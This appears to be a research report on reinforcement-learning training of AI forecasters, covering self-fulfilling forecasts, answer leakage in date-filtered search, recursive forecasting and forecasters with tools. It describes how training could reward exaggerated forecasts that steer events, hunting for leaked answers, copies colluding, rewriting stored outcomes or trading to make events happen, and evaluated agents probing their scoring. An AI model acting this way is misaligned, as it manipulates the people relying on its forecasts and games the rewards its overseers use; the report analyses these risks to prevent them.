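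Profits and product launches show that people use the forecasts, but not that the forecasts change events. A trader can make money just by predicting the outcome better than the market does. A forecast could influence an event through trading only if the trades moved the price, other people treated the price as information, and their reaction affected the outcome. The last step is unlikely in a football match but more plausible for a struggling company, whose lenders might demand higher interest after seeing the odds of bankruptcy rise.

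In the November 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic published about 100,000 forecasts made by a single agent. They cover 2027 revenue and earnings per share for every company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The agent forecast each measure under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios, once assuming that the scenario would happen and once assuming that it would not. Mantic says the agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

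Mantic presented this as a demonstration, and it gives no evidence that any company's revenue changed as a result. If investors and lenders came to rely on the same set of forecasts, a pessimistic one could raise a company's borrowing costs and force it to cut investment, making lower revenue more likely. This is plausible, but still conjecture. If each forecast were only one opinion among many, the slope of f would probably be well below 0.1, and exaggeration would add almost nothing to the reward. The incentive to exaggerate would become much stronger if a single forecaster gained the reach that Google has in search.

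## Training on events that have not happened yet

In live training, the model makes a forecast before the event, and the developer calculates the reward afterwards. Nobody has to hide later news from the model, because there is none yet. But if anyone acts on the forecast before the outcome is settled, the reward can start to favour forecasts that influence the outcome.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

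In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built what they believe is the first open environment in which AI agents learn from the outcomes of their own predictions. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, sensitive or impossible to settle objectively, which leaves about 2,000 for a typical business day. The system then groups questions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, 500 in all.

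At 20:00 each evening, the system releases a batch of questions that should resolve the next day. The model must search Google at least once before giving a probability, and it answers each question four times. The system saves every rollout to disk, including the searches, their results and the final forecast. The following evening, it looks up the outcomes, adds them to the saved rollouts and calculates the rewards. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, and an answer without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward. GRPO then updates the model, ignoring text from the search tool because the model didn't write it.

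On average, the system could not find an answer to 36% of the questions on the scheduled evening, partly because government figures can take days to appear. Waiting one more evening reduced this to 20%. Han and colleagues dropped the unanswered questions from training, so the models learned mostly from events whose outcomes were reported quickly.

They trained three small open models this way for eight days: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the saved copies from each day on the same set of new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days, in most subjects. In a separate four-day run with Qwen2.5-3B, training on more questions per day generally produced a better forecaster.

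A second test used multiple-choice and numerical questions as well as yes-or-no ones, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After eight days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 13.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 52.1 |

These numbers are weak evidence. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored zero mainly because it did not follow the required answer format, so much of its gain may be better formatting. The questions came from a single day, and GPT-5.5 had picked relatively easy ones. A day's set has at most five yes-or-no questions, so one answer could account for a 20-point change in that category. The comparison of successive copies is better evidence that delayed rewards can train a forecaster, though it also relies on one test day.

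Nobody outside the project appears to have been able to act on the training forecasts before the events. The rollouts stayed in storage until the outcomes were known, no step in the cycle published them, and the model's only tool was search. The search queries did leave the machine, but a query about the weather in Dallas, for example, would not affect the weather there.

The forecasts could not influence the outcomes because the developers kept them secret, although the timetable left time for such influence. The software would run unchanged if the developers sent each evening's forecasts to subscribers at 20:05. Han and colleagues list speculative trading and political targeting among the possible misuses of such agents, and both would involve acting on a forecast before its outcome is known.

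### Where training leads once forecasts are public

Suppose the company does publish its sales forecasts, and a forecast of p again gives sales a probability f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p of rising. The honest forecast is 2/3, and the best-scoring one is 100%. How the developer matches forecasts with outcomes determines which one training reaches.

One method treats the observed outcomes as ordinary data. The company publishes the same forecast for many similar products, counts how often sales rise, and uses that frequency as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 50%, sales rise 60% of the time, so the next forecast is 60%. Sales then rise 64% of the time, and 65.6% in the round after that. Each round reduces the gap between the forecast and 2/3 to 40% of its previous size, so the forecasts converge to 2/3.

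*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies this kind of response for predictions in general. In its basic model, the average outcome is a stable part that the predictor can't affect, plus β times the published prediction. Plain retraining converges only if β is between −1 and 1. Hardt also proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure β. In the sales example, the forecast rose by 10 points and then by 4, so β is 4/10, and the developer can calculate the honest forecast of 2/3 without waiting for retraining to converge.

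The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, which has the same title as the later survey, introduced this framework. It calls a forecast like 2/3 performatively stable and one like 100% performatively optimal. Its example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If the stable part of the bias is 0.1 and the prediction's influence is 0.4, which is at the edge of the range the paper allows, the coin's probability depends on the forecast in the same way as in the sales example. The paper's formulas then also give 2/3 and 100%.

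Policy-gradient training can end at the other answer. Suppose the company sells in many separate regions and sends a different rollout to the distributors in each. It scores each rollout on sales in that region alone. Near a forecast of p, the average update is proportional to

2(f(p) − p) + 0.4(2p − 1) = 0.4(1 − p)

These are the accuracy and influence terms again. Their sum is positive for every forecast below 100%, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 100%.

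Sending out separate rollouts makes sense for regions or individual customers, but a national election happens only once, so four rollouts on the same election must share one outcome, even if the developer publishes just one. The table shows the expected Brier penalty for each rollout in a group of two, where one forecasts 2/3 and the other forecasts 100%.

| Arrangement | Forecast of 2/3 | Forecast of 100% |
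|---|---|---|
| Both published, each with its own outcome | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| Shared outcome, after publishing 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| Shared outcome, after publishing 100% | 0.178 | 0.200 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better when the two rollouts have separate outcomes, but the honest forecast scores better when they share one, whichever forecast the company publishes. Publishing 100% still makes the event more predictable, but the other rollout benefits from that just as much.

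The same thing happens in larger groups. If the published forecast gives the event a probability of q, each rollout's expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The unpredictability term q(1 − q) is identical for every rollout, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. What remains, for G rollouts clustered around p, is an average update proportional to

(1 − 1/G) × 2(f(p) − p)

which is zero only at 2/3. If the updates are small enough for the luck of individual outcomes to average out, training settles there.

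This result is a calculation for one example and has not been tested in an experiment. The proof by Ye and colleagues that subtracting the mean preserves the direction of the update does not cover this case, because it assumes that the outcome is independent of the rollouts' forecasts. Publishing one of those forecasts breaks the assumption. The subtraction then changes the direction of the update, in this example for the better.

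The protection depends on details that a developer might alter for unrelated reasons. PPO, another common algorithm, usually compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average. Bereket and Leskovec found PPO almost perfectly calibrated on their invented questions, where forecasts could not affect the answers. With a published forecast, a learned baseline does not cancel the unpredictability term, and the average update becomes proportional to

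2(f(p) − p) + (0.4/G)(2p − 1)

With four rollouts per question, training settles at 70%, which gives the event a 68% chance. With one rollout, it goes to 100%.

| Training procedure | Forecast settles at | Resulting chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting to observed outcomes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Policy gradient, separate outcomes | 100% | 80% |
| Policy gradient, shared outcome, group average subtracted | 66.7% | 66.7% |
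| Policy gradient, shared outcome, learned baseline, four rollouts | 70% | 68% |

Dividing by the spread of rewards would also remove the protection, because in the group of two, a forecast of 100% scores better than one of 2/3 at least two-thirds of the time. FutureWorld trains with four rollouts that share one outcome, but it uses GRPO and normalises rewards within each group. If this includes the usual division by the spread, publishing its forecasts would not lead to honest ones, though its models' calibration did improve over the eight days.

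The calculation covers one question with one published forecast and mild influence (f has a slope below 1). It does not cover linked questions or a reward summed over several dates. When stronger influence creates several fixed points, as in the bank example, the result depends on where training starts. Choosing between finished models by their live scores would also restore the incentive, as Oesterheld and colleagues warned.

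Still, reinforcement learning on published forecasts does not always reward manipulation. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems whose environment reacts to them. It reports that earlier methods held the environment fixed while improving the policy, and so aimed only for stable policies. The paper treats this as a shortcoming and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy. For a forecaster, holding the environment fixed is an advantage, because training then does not reward the forecaster for influencing the outcome.

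### Market prices as the answer

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so some developers reward the model for matching a quantity that is available sooner, such as the Polymarket prices that Levy used. Nobody yet knows the answers to the questions being forecast, and a price depends less on luck than a single outcome does.

Levy used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to measure how much luck can affect training. In one version, Levy replaced each answer with either 0 or 100 at random, using the original answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. One run did nearly as well as training on the real answers, but another, with different random draws, did little better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

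Levy's models did not trade, so they could not affect the recorded prices. Predictions can affect a price if the model or its users trade on them before the developer records it. The original *Performative Prediction* paper gives stock prices as an example of this feedback, since predictions guide trading and trading sets the price. By contrast, Turtel and colleagues reported profits from simulated trades, which could not affect market prices.

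Suppose the price starts at 2/3 and trading moves it 40% of the way towards the model's forecast, p. The recorded price is then 0.4 + 0.4p, the same line as before. Levy's reward was the expected log score, calculated as if the price were the true probability, so the best forecast is again about 82%.

Scoring forecasts by their squared distance from the price avoids this exaggeration, since a perfect match scores zero at any price. The best forecast is then 2/3. But this reward penalizes errors too lightly. A forecast that is 10 points too high raises the price by 4 points, so the measured error is 6 points and the penalty is 36% of what it should be. If trading moved the price all the way to the forecast, every forecast would get a perfect score. The risk is greatest in small markets, where a few orders can set the price.

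### Whether the user will be glad

Supporters of forecasting training also want to ask the model questions such as "If I take this job, will I regret it?" and reward it according to how the person feels later. The person reading the forecast would be the one whose choices and feelings decide the answer, so the forecast could influence the outcome much more than a forecast about a public event would.

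Hardt's example of such a label is the time a visitor spends watching a video. A platform displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently, and people then watch them for longer. The prediction partly causes the behaviour that later confirms it. Career advice could work the same way. Someone who hears that they are unlikely to regret taking a job may start it with more confidence and enjoy it more.

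More predictable outcomes again produce better scores. Suppose a person has a 95% chance of being satisfied in a safe job and a 70% chance in a more ambitious one. Honest forecasts for the two have expected Brier penalties of 0.048 and 0.21, so a model that can affect the choice scores better if the person takes the safe job. It would score equally well if the person took a job they had a 95% chance of hating. Training on satisfaction would at least reward steering the person towards the good job over the one they would probably hate, although it would also reward flattery.

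A forecast can also prevent anyone from checking it. If the model predicts that someone will regret taking a job, that person may turn it down, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Live feedback therefore comes mostly from people the model did not discourage.

Advice also tends to lack the protection of a shared outcome, because each user normally sees one answer and has a separate result. This resembles the company that sends separate forecasts to separate regions, where policy-gradient training moved to 100%. Developers could avoid the problem by returning to archive training, using past decisions that other people made and judged without the model's advice.

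### Forecasting the next forecast

Developers can also grade a model's forecasts against its own later forecasts. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, proposes this as a way to get honest long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards arriving soon after it answers. In Arun's story, set in 2032, a model called Requiem makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead, but its three-month forecasts are polished and poor. This is because developers rewarded its short-range forecasts for accuracy but graded the longer ones immediately, on how good they looked.

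To fix this, Arun divides the three months into steps short enough to reward. For an election on 7 November, the process runs as follows.

| Date of forecast | What the model predicts | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September prediction of its October forecast | The answer it gives on 7 September |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | The answer it gives on 7 October |
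| 7 October | The election result | The result on 7 November |

Suppose the model's October forecast will give a candidate either an 80% or a 40% chance of winning, and in September these look equally likely. The September forecast with the smallest expected squared error against October's is 60%, which is also the candidate's actual chance given September's information. The same reasoning applies to the August forecast. If a mistake in October's forecast were predictable in September, it should also be detectable in October, when the model would have an incentive to correct it. Arun would explain all this to the model so that it understands why an unbiased forecast is its best strategy.

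A commenter on *higher order forecasts*, an essay about forecasts of other forecasts, suggested a similar chain for human forecasters. People have little incentive to bet carefully on an event in 2050, but they could bet on next year's forecast of it.

The arithmetic comes from temporal-difference learning, an older method in which each prediction learns from the one after it. Sutton, who introduced these methods in 1988, gave the example of a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Ordinary training waits until Saturday to correct Monday's prediction, whereas temporal-difference learning corrects it as soon as Tuesday's prediction differs. The update is

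V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current prediction, V(s′) is the next one, and α sets the size of the correction. The election example has no reward r from the world before the final step and no discount for delay, so γ is 1. If August's forecast is 50%, September's is 60% and α is 0.1, the update raises August's to 51%. Sutton wanted to make a system better at predicting, whereas Arun mainly wants a capable model to report what it can already predict, and hopes the method will work reasonably well even before any training.

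Ye and colleagues avoid the chain. Their model also forecasts the same event on several dates, but they score every forecast against the final outcome. The reward therefore doesn't depend on the model's later forecasts, but they have to wait for the event to calculate it. This method would not help with Requiem, which ignores rewards that come three months later.

Arun's method relies on each copy of the model maximizing only its own reward. Suppose the September forecast was 60% and the true chance in October is 80%. An honest October forecast gives the September copy a squared error of 0.04 and the October copy an expected penalty of 0.16. If the October copy forecasts 70% instead, the September copy's error falls to 0.01 and its own expected penalty rises to 0.17, so the total falls from 0.20 to 0.18. A model that maximized the combined reward would therefore shift its later forecasts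 toward its earlier ones. Arun raises the possibility of collusion between copies but is unsure how serious it would be.

Biases can also build up along the chain. If the model is known to lean towards optimism and adds 2 points at every step, October's forecast is 2 points too high, September's is 4 and August's is 6. Arun notes that this bias grows steadily under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. Actual training should reduce it, because the developer can measure and penalise the error at each step.

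Recursive forecasting does not remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking the same system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that they won't, and each company decides that caution is pointless and speeds up, so the forecast scores well. Arun expects the problem to be much harder if the system can also act in the world between forecasts.

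The whole chain depends on the last reward, because without a real outcome at the end, the forecasts could agree with one another and still be wrong. A flawed measurement of the outcome is also dangerous. If developers ask which technique will be best at detecting misaligned AI, and judge the answer by tests on models they deliberately made misaligned, training rewards the forecaster for naming the technique that does best on those tests, even if that technique would miss real cases.

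The model must also expect the developers to still control the final reward. If it expects hostile AI systems to have taken over by then, it may forecast whatever those systems would reward, and that expectation can influence every earlier step. Arun therefore advises against relying on the method to predict a takeover directly. Developers could instead ask about warning signs that would appear well before a takeover, such as the first failures of the safeguards around a powerful model, when they could still check the answer and give the reward themselves.

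## Forecasters that search, run code and choose their own evidence

In most of the training runs described so far, developers collected the evidence and the model only judged it. Newer systems also learn to do the research. The model decides what to look for, reads what it finds, runs calculations and gives a probability. The score on that probability is then used to train the model on all of these steps.

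### Why research moved into training

Training on prepared summaries levels off because the model gets no new information. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model search for its own evidence during training. Ye and colleagues, whose research agent is called AlphaBet, divide a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap, from failing to find evidence, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it found.

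Suppose the articles a model has read support a probability of 60%, but it reports 50%. Reading one more article from the archive would have moved the supported probability to either 80% or 40%, with equal chances. Under the Brier score, the information gap from missing that article is 0.2², or 0.04, and the reporting gap from saying 50% instead of 60% is 0.1², or 0.01. Training on fixed evidence can remove only the reporting gap.

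Such training may even make a model do less research. Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, in which the model answers from a few supplied passages, and then gave it search tools. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 without the training. Its Brier score improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. The worse result may partly reflect the answer format, because the model gave a probability for only one option and the scoring program split the remaining probability evenly among the others.

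### Time-masked environments

A time-masked environment lets a model research a past question using only what was available on the forecast date. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from 18.8 million news articles, and AlphaBet trains in it. The prompt gives the question, the rules for settling it and a date to treat as today. When the model searches, the software looks only at articles dated on or before that day and returns the five best matches, with a short extract from each. The model can then open an article, search again or run Python code. AlphaBet allows up to 200 tool calls before the model must submit its probabilities. The model does not see the outcome before a program scores its forecast.

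The software dates each article by the page's own publication or modification data, or by when a crawler saved the page if that data is missing. It removes later articles before ranking the rest. It serves stored copies, so a publisher's later edits do not reach the model.

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its pages, but its public interface can search only the current version. Mantic therefore keeps its own searchable copy of the full revision history, 1.32 terabytes of text, according to its November guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic also stored data for speed, because its training run would have taken about nine years under the request limits of outside services.

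A forecaster trained from the open model DeepSeek V3.1 uses what its developer calls a "cached internet". Its search tool covers old Wikipedia pages and a news service with dated articles. Its page reader fetches copies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. Search-trend and financial series stop at the forecast date. This cutoff usually keeps later information out of share prices, but official statistics can still leak it if they include figures revised after that date.

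Research tools help models forecast. In the Forecast-Dojo paper, Ye and colleagues tested 12 models with and without tools, and all 12 had better Brier scores with them. All 12 still did worse than the market, which scored 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model. These scores are for questions with several possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2 and are not comparable with the yes-or-no scores elsewhere in this report.

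### What the trained agents achieved

| Agent | Starting model | Training questions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Your Own Research | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | 265 Polymarket questions |
| AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 from Polymarket, each on several dates | 230 Polymarket questions, plus FutureX |
| Mantic's agent | Inkling 2 Small | Drawn from 45,000 generated from news | 200 numerical questions |
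| Cached-internet forecaster | DeepSeek V3.1 | Mainly Metaculus questions, plus personal decisions | 100 Metaculus questions |

Afifi and colleagues gave their model up to ten turns and three web searches per question. After training, it had a Brier score of 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. All the models used the same tools and could not see market prices. This lead means little, because answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market's prices still scored about 0.19.

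The change from the untrained model is the stronger result. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model submitted forecasts on nearly 100% of questions, up from 79%. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. The limit was three searches, so the untrained model was presumably often trying to search after reaching it, and part of the fall is probably just the model learning to stop.

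AlphaBet's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo questions, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. Ye and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from better research. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found, and had several models forecast from each collection without tools. Forecasts based on the trained agent's articles scored 0.011 to 0.016 better. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging evidence better, although the training was designed to teach research as well.

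Mantic had trouble finding enough questions. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia. It therefore used language models to write 45,000 questions from the news, such as how many ships Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as still being in the Persian Gulf on a given date. The starting model has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

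The agent roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 (medium) at a fifteenth of the cost on 200 questions dated after the starting model's knowledge cutoff. Training rewarded the agent partly for agreeing with the forecasts of several leading models, so reaching their level is less surprising than if it had learned from outcomes alone.

The developer of the cached-internet forecaster reports that it clearly beat much larger commercial models in the same environment, and that its scores were still improving after several thousand dollars of training. Gains from training with as few as three tool calls per question carried over to tests with ten. An early version entered live Metaculus contests in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, though it was still behind the best scaffolded systems. This suggests that at least some of its skill extends to events that had not happened yet.

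### In what sense these forecasters are agents

On the scale of agency in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, these systems rank well above a model that reads one prompt and answers. They also partly fit the stricter definition of an agent, because they choose their actions to learn more about the question.

A rollout published by Afifi and colleagues shows this pursuit. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model started at 15% and fell to 8% as its searches returned old background on sanctions. It then found an April article reporting ongoing nuclear talks, raised its estimate to 75% and opened the article. The talks were going through mediators, but only a meeting Trump attended in person would count. The model submitted 20%, and no such meeting took place.

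Its reward was 1 − (0.2 − 0)², or 0.96, the same as a model would have received for guessing 20% without searching. If the rollout has a positive advantage, training makes every query in it more likely, but only because of the final forecast. The other terms in these rewards are minor. Afifi and colleagues give a reward of 0.55 when the model fails to submit a forecast, less than the 0.75 it would always get for forecasting 50%, and AlphaBet loses points for badly formatted answers or calls to tools that don't exist.

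The planning also does not extend beyond the current question. One version of AlphaBet keeps a notebook while forecasting the same event on successive dates, but training credits each entry only for that day's forecast, and the notebook did not improve the scores. Ye and colleagues suggest crediting notes for the later forecasts they improve. That would make the model plan over weeks of simulated time, though it still could not affect the event.

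### The intermediate aims that accuracy rewards

Almost any goal makes some resources useful, and for a forecaster trained on accuracy the obvious one is evidence. In the earlier example of an event at 50%, one more document cut the lowest possible expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.09, so training favours searches that tend to find such documents.

Computing time is useful for the same reason. AlphaBet can simulate the remaining games in a season, but each piece of code must finish within ten seconds. If a tool let the model rent more machines, training on accuracy would reward renting them whenever a longer simulation improved the forecast. In the existing environments, the tool allowance resets for each forecast, and nothing the model obtains carries over to the next question. Training therefore rewards using resources well within one rollout but doesn't reward accumulating them.

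Access to other people's forecasts improves a model's score a great deal. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see market prices, all of them scored close to the market. Hiding the prices made the leading commercial models' scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest effect of training. The developer of the cached-internet forecaster found that training on heavily traded markets did not help much with other kinds of question, and suspects that the model had learned to look for a good forecast online instead of making its own.

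A forecaster that can search gains the most by finding a page that states the result. In the 50% example, this cuts the penalty from 0.25 to zero, a larger reduction than honest research could produce.

### How answers leak into old questions

Leakage is hard to prevent because web pages change. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using its filter for pages published before a given date. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for information from after that date. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. An agent that opens only three or four pages per question would find an answer less often.

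They found four main ways for later information to get through:

- Publishers update pages but keep the original date. A database of missile launches from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article can carry new links. Beside a 2016 article, a list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- The date on a page can be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
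- A missing event can be informative. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that mentions no war settles whether there was a war by 2024.

The order of search results can leak information about later events even if none of the pages mention them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The search returns mostly articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became famous only with the Hamas attack of 2023. Removing later articles does not fix this if the search engine was trained on later data about what people find relevant.

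El Lahib and colleagues measured how leakage affects scores on 93 questions from 2025 that each had at least one page revealing the answer. Without any pages, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 (lower is better). An average of 74 clean pages per question barely improved the score, to 0.242, but about five pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer cut it by more than half, to 0.108. The same model graded the pages for leakage, so its misreadings may affect both the grades and the forecasts. In a check of 134 pages, most of its grades matched people's or differed by one level.

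### Why training would strengthen the search for answers

Suppose four rollouts research an event with a 60% chance of happening. Three find ordinary evidence and forecast 60%. The fourth finds a leaked result and forecasts 99% or 1%, depending on the outcome.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the three honest rollouts | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reward of the rollout with the leak | 1.00 | 1.00 |
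| Advantage of the rollout with the leak | +0.12 | +0.27 |

A rollout that finds a page leaking the answer beats the others however the question resolves. A forecast made without the leak may win on one question and lose on the next, so its advantages partly cancel out. Training makes every token in the leaked rollout more likely, including the query that found the page, and over thousands of questions the model would learn which queries tend to find such pages. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because finding a leaked answer is rewarded as if it were excellent research.

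Agents on other tasks do find answers this way. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes searches that drift from a question's subject towards material about the test itself, which sometimes includes the answer. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that agents retrieved reference answers and records left by earlier agents working on the same questions. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how they were being scored. This is only suggestive for forecasting, because those agents had a different task and far more freedom to act than a forecaster with only a search tool.

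The fall in searches in *Do Your Own Research* isn't evidence that training taught the model to look for leaks. But it doesn't rule this out, since a model that knew where to find them would also need fewer searches.

Afifi and colleagues filter pages in three stages. The software never opens prediction markets or known copies of them. It then drops results dated after the forecast date and deletes individual lines that contain later facts. Finally, Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, screens what is left. On a set of labelled examples, Haiku made no mistakes, while four other models tended to throw away valid evidence.

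The filter can itself reveal information. In one published rollout, the software rejected a Wikipedia page with a message that the page contained the date 18 June 2026, a week after the forecast date. This suggests that something worth recording happened that day. A model could in principle learn to use such rejections, for instance by searching for both possible outcomes and comparing how many pages were rejected in each search. In the Iran rollout, the trained model wrote that it should avoid "outcome words" in its searches so as not to retrieve later information. It followed the rule, but its reasoning evidently took into account that later information existed. A simple remedy is to give the same message for a rejected page as for a missing one.

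Live questions are the best check for leaks, because their answers do not exist yet. A model that depends on leaks should do much worse on them than on archived questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum review, casts doubt on claims that AI matches superforecasters when those claims are based only on resolved questions, partly because many of the studies report leaks. Developing a model on resolved questions can still produce real skill. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company improved its agent mostly on resolved questions, and that the agent then ranked first of 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament.

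### Tools that read and tools that act

Search, page reading and calculation only bring information to the model. A leaked answer found this way spoils the training but does not change the event. But tools that post messages, send emails, place trades or edit records can change the event or the record that settles the question.

Suppose a model must forecast whether a thinly traded share will close above $10 on Friday, and the chance is 60%. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the model can also buy shares, and its order raises the chance to 90%, it can honestly report 90% and reduce the expected penalty to 0.09. A calibration check would not catch this, because the forecast is accurate. Such a check can sometimes catch a forecaster that influences events only through its published forecasts, because that forecaster often scores best by exaggerating.

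Acting also defeats a protection that applied to published forecasts. When several rollouts share one outcome, subtracting the group's average reward can cancel the benefit of making the event more predictable. But if only one rollout places the order, only its forecast takes the order into account. It forecasts 90% and has an expected penalty of 0.09, while a rollout that still forecasts 60% has an expected penalty of 0.18. Training therefore reinforces placing the order. This advantage would disappear only if the other rollouts raised their forecasts to account for such orders.

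Ye and colleagues prove that their reward favours good research and honest reporting, assuming that the model's behaviour affects neither the outcome nor the archive. This assumption is reasonable for their tools, because the code runs without access to the network or local files. It would fail if the model ordered shares, which would affect the outcome, or published a post that later searches returned, which would change the archive.

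On archived questions, a model has little to gain by acting on the world, but it could still gain by changing the recorded answers. If its code could write to the place where the developer stores outcomes, changing a 0 to a 1 would be the easiest way to get a perfect score. On live questions, editing a web page that the developer uses to settle the outcome would have the same effect.

Some developers already combine forecasting with trading. *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes an agent that uses Claude models to compare news with the prices of political contracts on Kalshi. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object that some benchmarks for forecasting agents measure trading profit, which also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Rewarding profit also has a safety drawback. The reward is no longer neutral between outcomes, because a trader who holds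 a contract that pays out if an event happens gains directly from making it happen.

Reading and acting overlap somewhat. Opening a live web page sends a request to someone else's computer, and some links confirm an order or cancel a subscription when a program follows them. Using a stored archive prevents this because every query goes to the developer's own database, although Mantic built its archive mainly for speed.

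Developers have a reason to give a forecaster live internet access once training ends. In live contests, a version of the cached-internet forecaster with ordinary live tools did better than one limited to the tools it had trained with. A live browser gives better access to the news, but unless the developer restricts it, it can also log in to accounts and submit forms.

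## How a model trained only on past questions might still try to influence events

Suppose a company trains its forecaster only on resolved questions, keeps leaked answers out of the archive and gives the finished model no tools that act on the world. Training never rewarded the model for influencing an event. When the company starts to publish the forecasts, the model can influence events through them for the first time. Its behavior then depends on what it learned from the archive, and the same training could have taught it different things.

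### Two models with the same record

Training can teach a model something other than what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked competent on data like their training data.

A forecaster could likewise learn either of two rules. Under the first, it works out the probability q of the event and reports it. Under the second, it reports whichever p has the highest expected score

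S(p, f(p))

where f(p) is the chance it expects the event to have once it has answered p. For an archived question, f(p) equals q whatever the model answers, and a proper scoring rule makes q the best report, so the two rules always give the same forecast. Ye and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises their training reward is also an optimal forecaster on the archive. Both rules satisfy the theorem, so it cannot tell a developer which one the model has learned.

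The rules give different answers once people read the forecasts. In the earlier sales example, where publishing a forecast of p gives sales a 0.4 + 0.4p chance of rising, a model following the first rule gives the honest forecast of 2/3. A model following the second gives 100%, using the same rule it followed in training.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways in which a predictor might come to use its predictions to influence events, even if no gradient passed through the effects of those predictions during training. The model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Training on historical data might generalise badly to a setting where the model has information showing that its predictions influence events. Selection pressures, such as competition between companies, might favour predictors that influence events. Finally, developers might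 create powerful models by some process other than gradient updates, in which case an argument about gradients would not apply.

### Searching for the best-scoring forecast

A model that reasons before it answers could carry out such a search in plain words. It would list a few possible forecasts, work out how readers would respond to each, and keep the one with the best expected score. It could also do something equivalent inside its network, where nobody would see it.

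This search is unnecessary on yes-or-no questions from an archive, because the answer is always q. It is more useful on questions that ask for a name, because the model must also compare candidates. Under the reward that Chandak and colleagues use, a name with a chance q of being right earns q + q² on average if the model reports q as its probability.

Suppose that two politicians have chances of 40% and 38% of becoming prime minister. Publishing a forecast that names the second would raise that politician's chance to 48%, while publishing one that names the first would change nothing. The expected reward is then 0.56 for naming the first and 0.71 for naming the second. A model that compares the expected rewards of its possible answers would name the second, and its stated probability of 48% would be accurate.

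A model with this habit could start steering events without further training if it recognised that people act on its answers.

### Reward-seekers and how far ahead they look

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about that grader. By this definition, a model can earn high rewards without seeking them, as an honest forecaster does. A model may also seek reward in one kind of task and not in another, so a result from coding does not establish how a model behaves when forecasting.

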